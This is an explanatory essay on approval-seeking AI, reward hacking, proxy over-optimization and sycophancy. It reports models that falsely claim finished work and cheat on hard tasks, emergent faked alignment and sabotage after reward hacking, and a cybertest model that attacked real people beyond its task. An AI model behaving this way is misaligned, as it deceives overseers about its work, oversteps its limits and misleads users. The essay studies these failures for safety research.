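Christiano also raised the possibility that a system that has always worked for ratings might one day confirm that nobody is rating it. It would never have faced this situation in training, and its aim might no longer be clear. Redwood Research describes the same moment as a way for a system with modest goals to acquire ambitious ones, since it might start to reflect on what it wants and end up with any goals at all.

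### Systems that try to look successful

By 2026 researchers had much more behaviour to study. It bears on four candidates for what these systems want:

- people's approval;
- apparent success, meaning that the task looks finished to whoever checks it;
- the reward itself;
- nothing in particular, because their behaviour comes from a patchwork of habits that each did well in training.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could be interrupted partway through. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.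 When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

He tried to prevent this with a checklist, and let the model stop only after it printed a statement that every item was complete. Sometimes it printed the statement when items were unfinished. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model would cite a lack of time, although it had no deadline. On some sets of very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

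Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, but he suspects that much or most of it comes from a mix of motives that happened to do well in training. The model's honesty under questioning supports this, because a system whose overriding goal was to look successful would have lied about the conversion. In another case, a model merging several approaches to a problem didn't mention that one was blatant cheating, but said so immediately when he asked. Models may have learned to write upbeat reports because graders rewarded them, and to answer direct questions honestly because other training rewarded that.

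The model took a hint from a human user much more seriously than a complaint from an AI reviewer. This may be a sign that it wants approval and cares more about what people think, or its training may have taught it that only complaints from people count.

All of this is one researcher's experience of giving the models unusually hard work with little supervision. He couldn't always tell misplaced motives from lack of ability. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would shrink greatly within a year, but he expected similar ones to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what good work looks like.

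Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was more optimistic about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), calling most of them "pretty well aligned". He noted that people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record of its work. Greenblatt's complaints come mostly from work where that is difficult. The two disagree less than this suggests, since Greenblatt doesn't think the models he used were pursuing a coherent hidden goal, and Hubinger is very worried about later models.

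Companies might try to fix the problem by training models on their real work for customers. Greenblatt warns that this could teach a model to care about whether anyone ever notices a trick, even long after the task ends. This training would also use some of Ngo's expensive checks as training data, which would remove part of the protection he was counting on. The goal of appearing to succeed would then increasingly resemble the goal in Cotra's story, where each penalty makes the system more patient.

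### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to do this. They told a model about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the tricks could work.

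As the researchers expected, a model trained on programming tasks learned to cheat on them. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though the tasks required none of this. Safety training with ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent.

These results don't fit a simple wish for reward, because a system that only wanted high scores would have no obvious reason to help a malicious stranger. They fit a wish for approval even less. Hubinger explains them through *misaligned personas*. A language model can imitate many kinds of character, and rewarding it for cheating strengthens the kind that cheats, along with that character's other traits. On this account, the system's wants depend partly on which kind of character would behave as it did in training. Of the four candidates,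 the patchwork is closest to this account, though the pieces could belong to one consistent character.

A remedy called *inoculation prompting* further supports this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Since the same conduct earns the same reward in both cases but the resulting models differ, nobody can infer a system's motives solely from what its training rewarded. The remedy may be incomplete, however, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

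Hubinger considers misaligned personas a fairly manageable problem for now, because the bad characters have been easy to recognise. In early 2024 he gave them a 10–15% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 20–25% to training on long tasks in the real world, which he still considers the most concerning danger. A model that learns to run a business for profit gets rewarded for acquiring resources and influence. With enough of this training, it might develop long-term goals of its own and behave well to protect them. Training would then have nothing to correct in its results, and those goals could be almost anything. When Hubinger wrote the essay, developers had done little training of this kind. Such an agent would resemble the influence-seeking systems in Part II of Christiano's essay and fit none of the four candidates.

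### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

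The model's written reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the attack would be weak evidence about its motives. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added evidence that the person running the project was real and had nothing to do with the test. Then they let it continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful and whether the test allowed it.

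After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was not allowed. After all sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

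Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the person running the project, and all 15 were arguments that the person was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that this person must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. If the models had just been confused, they should sometimes have given bad arguments that the person was real.

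This is evidence that the model didn't want approval of its actions, the goal that the graceful-failure view most depends on. Mythos 5 could predict that people would object, since it said so when asked, but it attacked anyway. A wish for reward or for apparent success would explain the attack, because getting the protected data would count as a success regardless of the method. Neither wish explains why the model freely admitted that the attack was wrong. A patchwork would explain both the attack and the admission if long tasks and direct questions trigger different habits. The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions about them, much as safety training in chats failed to carry over to agent work in Anthropic's earlier study.

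The explicit ban gives Ngo some support, since one plain instruction achieved what sixteen pieces of evidence about harm did not. An AI security service built on such a model might obey a rule against searching homes without a warrant, yet, if it had no such rule, fail to infer from residents' distress that it shouldn't search without one. The ban didn't always work, though it might have worked more often in the user's own instructions than in the model's notes.

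### Why human approval-seeking is a poor guide

The idea that an approval-seeking machine would be considerate is appealing partly because people who want others to like them mostly don't rob their friends, even when they could get away with it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, traces this restraint to a brain mechanism he calls *Approval Reward*.

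Byrnes thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner with built-in rewards, such as those for eating when hungry. One of these, Approval Reward, is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good when the other person seems pleased and bad when she seems upset. Imagining her reaction has the same effect, but weaker. As a result, people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Someone who has to save for three months to buy a car feels a little pride at each deposit, so some of the reward comes before the car does.

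Training usually rewards a machine for what it visibly does, whereas in people, Approval Reward also responds to private thoughts and plans. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button each time he notices a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following them, so it could still break them in private. If it could see him press the button, it would come to want the button pressed and eventually grab it.

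Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain an intuition behind Christiano's hopes for corrigible AI. Christiano once remarked that if people were trying to help some creatures who hated the help, normal people would say to try something else. Byrnes agrees, but thinks they would say so because they have Approval Reward. Approval Reward also leaves people fairly relaxed about their own values changing over the years. By contrast, a machine that simply has a goal for next week has a reason to make sure it still has that goal tomorrow. Byrnes expects powerful reinforcement learning agents to lack Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

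The main objection is that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before a person starts rewarding them. Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people. One reader argued that developers were already building sophisticated systems that don't ruthlessly maximize anything, and could go on doing so. Byrnes replied that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. He argued that to get further, developers will have to rely on systems that work out for themselves how to achieve an outcome, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to become superhuman at Go.

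His reply depends on language models reaching a ceiling, which they have not done as of late 2026. His account is therefore more useful as a warning about adding ever more reinforcement learning than as a description of current systems. Mythos 5 seems somewhere in between. When asked about the attack, it gave the answer a decent person would give, but it didn't act on that answer during a long task.

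Human approval-seeking is not entirely reliable either. Another reader told Byrnes about deliberately replacing the imagined people whose approval mattered with a chosen fictional character. The reader had been unhealthily selfless and now felt proud of doing selfish things. A machine that could rewrite its own motives might go much further. Byrnes also has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI.

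### When approval and the record disagree

To tell the four candidates apart, developers would have to watch what a system does when people approve of one action but the recorded reward is higher for another.

Suppose a software fault reverses the city residents' survey answers, so that a month they rate 9 goes into the database as a 1. The system is trained on that database, and it discovers the fault.

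| What the system wants | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| Residents' approval | Keep doing what residents like, even though its recorded score is terrible |
| Apparent success | Show the council whichever figures make its work look best |
| Recorded reward | Make residents unhappy and keep quiet about the fault |
| Nothing in particular | Admit the fault if anyone asks, but perhaps exploit it during a long task |

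Here, a system that simply follows instructions would behave much like one that wants approval. To tell them apart, the council could order something necessary but unpopular, such as closing a street market, and see whether the system carries it out.

How quickly behaviour changes is also evidence of what a system wants. Redwood Research expects a system that seeks reward to adapt after very little training, or after only a trustworthy description of what now earns reward, because it only has to change a belief. Habits should take longer to retrain. A system that wants residents' approval shouldn't change its behaviour until the residents change their minds. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues used this kind of conflict, but the conflict was between the grader's preferences and another authority's, so the grader's good opinion and the recorded score still favoured the same behaviour.

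The system also has to believe the situation is real. A reward-seeker that suspects a test may report the fault because it expects honesty to earn a high score. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often. They saw no attacks from Claude Opus 5.5, but think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. The conflict also has to arise during long, difficult work, since Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when simply asked.

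## How far approval and interests separate under strong optimization

People who are safe usually feel safe, so a security service that works to raise residents' ratings a little will do them some good. A far more capable system might push ratings as high as they can go. Researchers have studied that case with mathematical models and measured milder versions of it in language models.

### Goods that the proxy leaves out

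*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by how much there is of each good people value. People's welfare *U* rises with the amount of every good. A shared resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0 for a state of the world *s*, prevents unlimited amounts of everything, and each good has a minimum level. A robot receives a proxy for *U* that includes only some of the goods, then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the resource limit allows.

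They prove that if this process settles, every good the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum. Suppose the process has settled and residents still have some privacy, which the survey doesn't cover. The security service could reduce that privacy a little further, freeing officers and cameras for something the survey does cover. That would raise the score, so the process had not settled. The argument requires only that privacy can be traded for something that raises the score, not that the system aims to reduce privacy.

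The floor might be tolerable, of course. The main theorem in the paper gives two conditions under which there is no limit to the damage:

- For every level of welfare, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- An omitted good can fall far enough.

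When both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, however low, and keep it there. This is true whichever goods the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one, and whatever route the robot takes. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the compactness condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with every other pair they might have picked.

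### A bounded loss and an unbounded one

How far welfare drops depends on the good that the proxy neglects. In a hypothetical example, a city divides 100 units of effort between making residents feel informed (*a*) and actually informing them (*b*). It starts with *a* = 10 and *b* = 90, and the system then shifts effort from *b* to *a*. The table shows how welfare changes under two formulas.

| a | b | Welfare = √a + √b | Welfare = ln a + ln b |
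|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit as b nears 0 |

Pursuing the same proxy in the same way fails mildly in the city with square roots and disastrously in the one with logarithms. With square roots, plenty of *a* partly makes up for having no *b*, and residents end up about a fifth worse off than they began. With logarithms, no amount of *a* can make up for a lack of *b*. Once *b* is scarce, residents lose about another 2.3 points with each further tenfold cut.

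Welfare also follows a similar path in the two cities for most of the process. It peaks and returns to its starting level at the same points in both, so the council can't easily learn from early experience which kind of good it is neglecting.

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem shows only what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. He also points out that the compactness condition excludes any measure of welfare that has a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

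In his own example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy measures only happiness. Pure optimization for happiness leaves them with about 4.25 units in total, whether they start with 2 units of each or 3. That is a slight gain in the first case and a loss of nearly a third in the second. People stand to lose more when they start with more of what the proxy leaves out.

Neth therefore proposes a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds when people now have more than the minimum of some good that the proxy omits, and every feasible world with the minimum of that good is worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Both cities meet the condition, including the one that uses square roots, so it implies harm but not whether the loss is modest or ruinous. It also doesn't specify how long the decline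 takes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a way to grade the harm. They compare the value *V* that an AI system achieves with two others: the value V₀ if nobody deploys the system, and the value V₁ of a world that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, V₁ might be the value of a random jumble of blocks where a city had stood. A failure is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

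V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁)

At η = 1, the system has undone everything people had built up. A city at a = 90 falls well short of its best but is no worse off than it would be without the system, so this measure doesn't count it as harmed. Because the measure covers only expected value, a city could score well on it and still have lost the ability to change course.

### Changing the proxy along the way

People usually keep supervising a system after giving it a goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model this case, with a person who checks on the robot at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or turn it off. If the robot might squander a good that the proxy omits for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. The outlook is better if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices omitted goods only as much as it must to increase the goods it is scored on.

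With an efficient robot, the person should choose as the proxy the goods that currently add the most welfare for the resources they use. Small improvements in that proxy then improve welfare. As the world changes, the person chooses again. In both example cities, the council would let the system raise *a* only until it reached 50, because at that point an extra unit of either good adds the same welfare.

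A stronger result holds if the robot can also keep every omitted good steady. If the person then always pairs the most sensitive good with the least sensitive one, the process converges on the best possible world.

Neth doubts that people could follow this recipe. They would have to measure every good and how much it matters at each moment, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse and looking for a better proxy. Even that requires people to recognise the decline, which is difficult when the effects are delayed or something else is making life worse at the same time. The robot must also let people interrupt it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume too.

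### Goals that pass a strict test

Developers might instead test a system's goal before they let it act. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a catastrophic goal could pass tests far stronger than any that exist. They call a goal catastrophic if human value falls to the lowest level possible in the system's world as the system's power to optimize grows without limit.

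One test limits the share of states that the system values differently from people. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a single error is enough for catastrophe. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. A system can value the other three settings exactly as people do and still rank the collision highest. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and the test would have to rule out a mistake about any of them. If people regard some states as perfect, catastrophe requires the system to be wrong about all of those and one more, so the test can allow more errors.

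Another test applies to a world that varies continuously. It allows a goal to differ slightly from human values nearly everywhere and greatly in a small region. However strict this test is, some catastrophic goal will always pass it. One example is a goal that matches human values except for a very thin spike at the worst state. Random sampling will almost never find the spike, but a powerful enough optimizer will end up there.

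The last test requires the system's goal to include everything people care about, but allows different trade-offs. A restaurant's AI might have a goal that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. More generally, for any outcome in which no good can increase without another decreasing, some goal that passes this test will lead to it. The worst of those outcomes therefore determines how bad things can get.

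For the city's two goods, a system that maximizes 2a + b gives *b* positive weight but still drives it to zero. One that maximizes 9 ln a + ln b gives *b* a much smaller weight but stops reducing it at 10. To preserve an indispensable good, a system has to treat it as indispensable as well as value it.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They call their spiked goal unnatural and expect the most natural goals that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each goal that training might produce. Training seems to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

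### Mistakes that training might really make

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a less contrived error. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables, for example, may order them to stay healthy. The paper shows that a common way of learning rewards from such choices can treat eating vegetables as a goal in itself.

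In the paper's main example, an agent waits a long time in a state worth 0 per step, passes through an unpleasant state worth −1, reaches a valuable goal, and then starts waiting again. If the goal is worth 20 and the wait averages 100 steps, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the unpleasant state is +1, because people are glad when the agent gets that far. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the unpleasant state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good and actually earns −1 per step, the worst result possible.

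In a video game, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value each short stretch in which a patient resists a compulsion, and never moves the patient on to the longer stretches that would cure them.

The error is harmful because the agent adds up rewards over time. An agent that just took the highest-rated next step would leave the unpleasant state, because the goal is rated even higher. This is another reason to prefer Christiano's Arthur to a system that plans for years of good ratings.

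The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a useful but unrewarding stage can recur often and the best outcomes can't. They also note that a well-meaning company would notice and fix the therapist's behaviour, but the system might then get stuck at some other intermediate step.

A broader argument for pessimism appears in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). It concerns fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, as approval of results does, and asks how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain to be safe in the hands of an extremely capable agent. The answer is roughly

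(information needed to pick out one safe outcome) × (number of safe outcomes to list)

The list has to be long because most safe outcomes will be unreachable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Incompetent agents are harmless under the same conditions. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, a suitably limited agent with an imperfect objective can do better than no agent at all.

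This goes beyond showing that bad objectives exist, but it relies on a strong assumption. In the basic theorem, the agent can't use what it learns about how good one outcome is to judge any other. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them. Human preferences have much more structure than either version assumes. Nearly every outcome in which everyone is dead is terrible, and a system can learn this without a list of such outcomes. The argument is therefore more persuasive about the finer details of a good future than about survival. It also assumes that nobody updates the objective, and the paper leaves open whether it applies to trained models whose parameters no longer change.

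### Over-optimization in language models

Developers had often seen language models get worse when optimized too hard against a reward model, but human ratings were too expensive for careful measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. As they optimized GPT-3 models against these proxies, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

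Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. The researchers used two methods of optimization. In *best-of-n*, the model writes *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. By these formulas, a developer who goes twice as far as the peak in best-of-n has lost the whole gain, and under reinforcement learning the same happens at about 2.7 times the distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. A larger language model didn't over-optimize more, which is mildly reassuring, and a penalty for moving away from the starting point worked much like stopping early.

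The fall needs an explanation, because ordinary noise wouldn't cause it. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true score is also normal, then the expected true gain is

proxy gain × Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in approval also serves people's interests, so more optimization always helps somewhat. This changes when the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, a residents' panel might misjudge most police plans slightly and a few completely. The highest-rated plan out of a million is then probably one that the panel completely misjudged.

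*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results of this kind. Optimization stays useful when the true value has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, in some cases without limit. The results cover particular families of distributions, and many assume that the error is unrelated to the true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption and find that dropping it doesn't change the kind of effect when both tails are light. They also construct a case of over-optimization in which only the error has a heavy tail.

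A direct successor to the 2022 study appeared in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Optimizing harder without more data soon stops helping, and more data helps very slowly. If a thousand comparisons buy a certain improvement, the formula requires about a trillion to double it. Their experiments picked or reweighted responses that a model had already written, so they haven't yet tested the law on models that go through further training.

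A month later, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used different kinds of AI judge to train language models to write stories. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately trained the better writers. One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 with further training. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the results. Either way, accuracy on the fixed test poorly predicted what happened under optimization, because the writers kept producing stories unlike those in the test.

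All three experiments used another model as the gold standard, and the worst result was bad writing. They show that the gap between proxy and goal can widen under optimization pressure, but not how much people would lose if a system with real power optimized a proxy in the same way.

### What approval has to cover

Whether an approval-optimizing AI fails gracefully depends more on which interests approval tracks than on how accurate it is on average. A reward model that is right 99% of the time can be wrong about exactly the plans a powerful optimizer will select. A cruder model that misjudges many small things but always gives a low score to plans that get people killed will do much less harm.

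Survival is indispensable in the sense of the logarithmic formula, because a dead resident gets nothing from a high safety rating. But people object to killing when they see it, so survival is seldom one of the goods that approval omits, unless the system has seized the rating process or can hide the deaths.

The ability to correct the system is more likely to be lost. It depends on safeguards such as independent auditors, rival services and staff who could run the emergency line by hand. These cost money, residents rarely notice them, and an auditor who publishes bad news lowers the ratings. The theorem predicts that a system will deplete goods like these. Losing them also disables the remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, because people can no longer replace the proxy. The current one becomes permanent, and everything else it omits is at risk too.

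The model probably exaggerates how often this happens. It assumes that goods compete for resources but never help one another, though an honest auditor, for example, may make residents trust the service more. It also assumes that the system optimizes fully.

A city may be able to protect a neglected good without measuring it very well. If the council in the illustration guaranteed that *b* never fell below 20, the system would stop at a = 80. Welfare would be 13.4 under the square-root formula and 7.4 under the logarithmic one. Both are higher than at the start, so the council wouldn't need to know which formula was right. But the system would gain by getting around the guarantee, so someone would have to be able to enforce it.

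## Whether people notice when approval misleads them

A city council can enforce a guarantee or replace a bad survey only if somebody notices that residents' ratings no longer reflect their interests. The graceful-failure view depends on people noticing this in time to act. By late 2026, researchers had looked for evidence that people notice, both in experiments and in ordinary conversations with AI models.

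### What users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

Suppose a resident has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could tell her that the forest is worthless scrub when endangered species live there. It could describe the forest accurately but pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife, against her own values. Or she might understand and value the forest but be busy, so she asks the assistant to write her public comment and sends something that doesn't express her position. Losing a skill isn't enough to count as this kind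 of harm, because someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees the world just as accurately.

The researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. One version of Claude discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a case is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information. For values, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant, and for actions, if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. In a test, more than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the counts are approximate.

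Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion was much more common on personal subjects than technical ones, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

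The assistant seldom invented facts and far more often agreed with what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them. The assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with theories of larger conspiracies. They rarely checked whether any of it was true, and people who want agreement are unlikely to notice when an assistant agrees too easily.

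To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table's first two rows come from the December sample, and the last two come from the rated conversations.

| | Beliefs | Values | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | 0.076% | Lower, but above 0.01% | Lower, but above 0.01% |
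| Signs that distortion had happened | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
| Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Thumbs-up rate with signs that distortion had happened | Above average | Below average | Below average |

The signs in the last row were often expressions of regret. Some users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them, for example to an ex-partner, and came back to say "it wasn't me". These conversations got fewer thumbs up than average. But most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and their conversations got more thumbs up than average. Users therefore tended to rate the assistant poorly when they had discovered its mistake and well when they hadn't.

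High ratings don't prove that anyone was misled, though. Many people are glad to have help with a difficult message, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust wish to defer. Only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

The study also can't show lasting harm. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish a user who recovers from a delusion within a week from one who loses his family over it. They could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so their figures are probably too low. In the rated conversations, potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have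 become more willing to talk about their troubles.

Developers don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 requests designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model to select the best answers. This reward model was trained to favour answers that were honest and harmless as well as helpful. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore safer than users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

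### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after about five days, though it had done well on nearly every measure. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

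The checks before release missed this. Trial users liked the model, and it generally did well on the standard tests of behaviour. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

Once the update was public, people noticed quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, called the episode a big story and had already heard from several journalists. OpenAI also saw signs of the problem in early use and feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back first and paying users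 later the same day.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the model's metrics are good. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The episode gives some support to the graceful-failure view, because people disliked the flattery once it became blatant, said so, and had the old model back within a week. It also gives some support to the slow-failure view, because ratings favoured the flattery at every stage where OpenAI relied on them. Complaints and press coverage prompted the correction, and a company that had looked only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have kept the update.

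Both sides have to explain why ordinary users liked the model in the trial and complained about it a few days later. A likely reason is that a thumbs up rates only a single reply. Someone who reads a warm reply to her business plan can say whether she likes it, but not whether the model praises every business plan. The public could compare replies, and regular users remembered what ChatGPT had been like the week before. Those comparisons help people notice a sudden change, but they help much less with flattery that was there all along or that grows a little with each update.

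### Everyday flattery

Flattery of that steadier kind is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 widely used models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told these posters that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder reports one example, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

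Cheng and colleagues then tested how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a dispute and an AI's answer to it, and imagined that they were the person asking. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half of the answers were flattering, and the researchers randomly assigned which kind each participant got. Participants then gave ratings from 1 to 7.

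| Effect of flattery | Reading about a dispute | Discussing their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the user was in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the answers | Up 9% | Up 9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so being wary of AI doesn't seem to give much protection. In the second experiment, the flattering AI endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The AI that didn't flatter was unusual, and the researchers had to build it specially.

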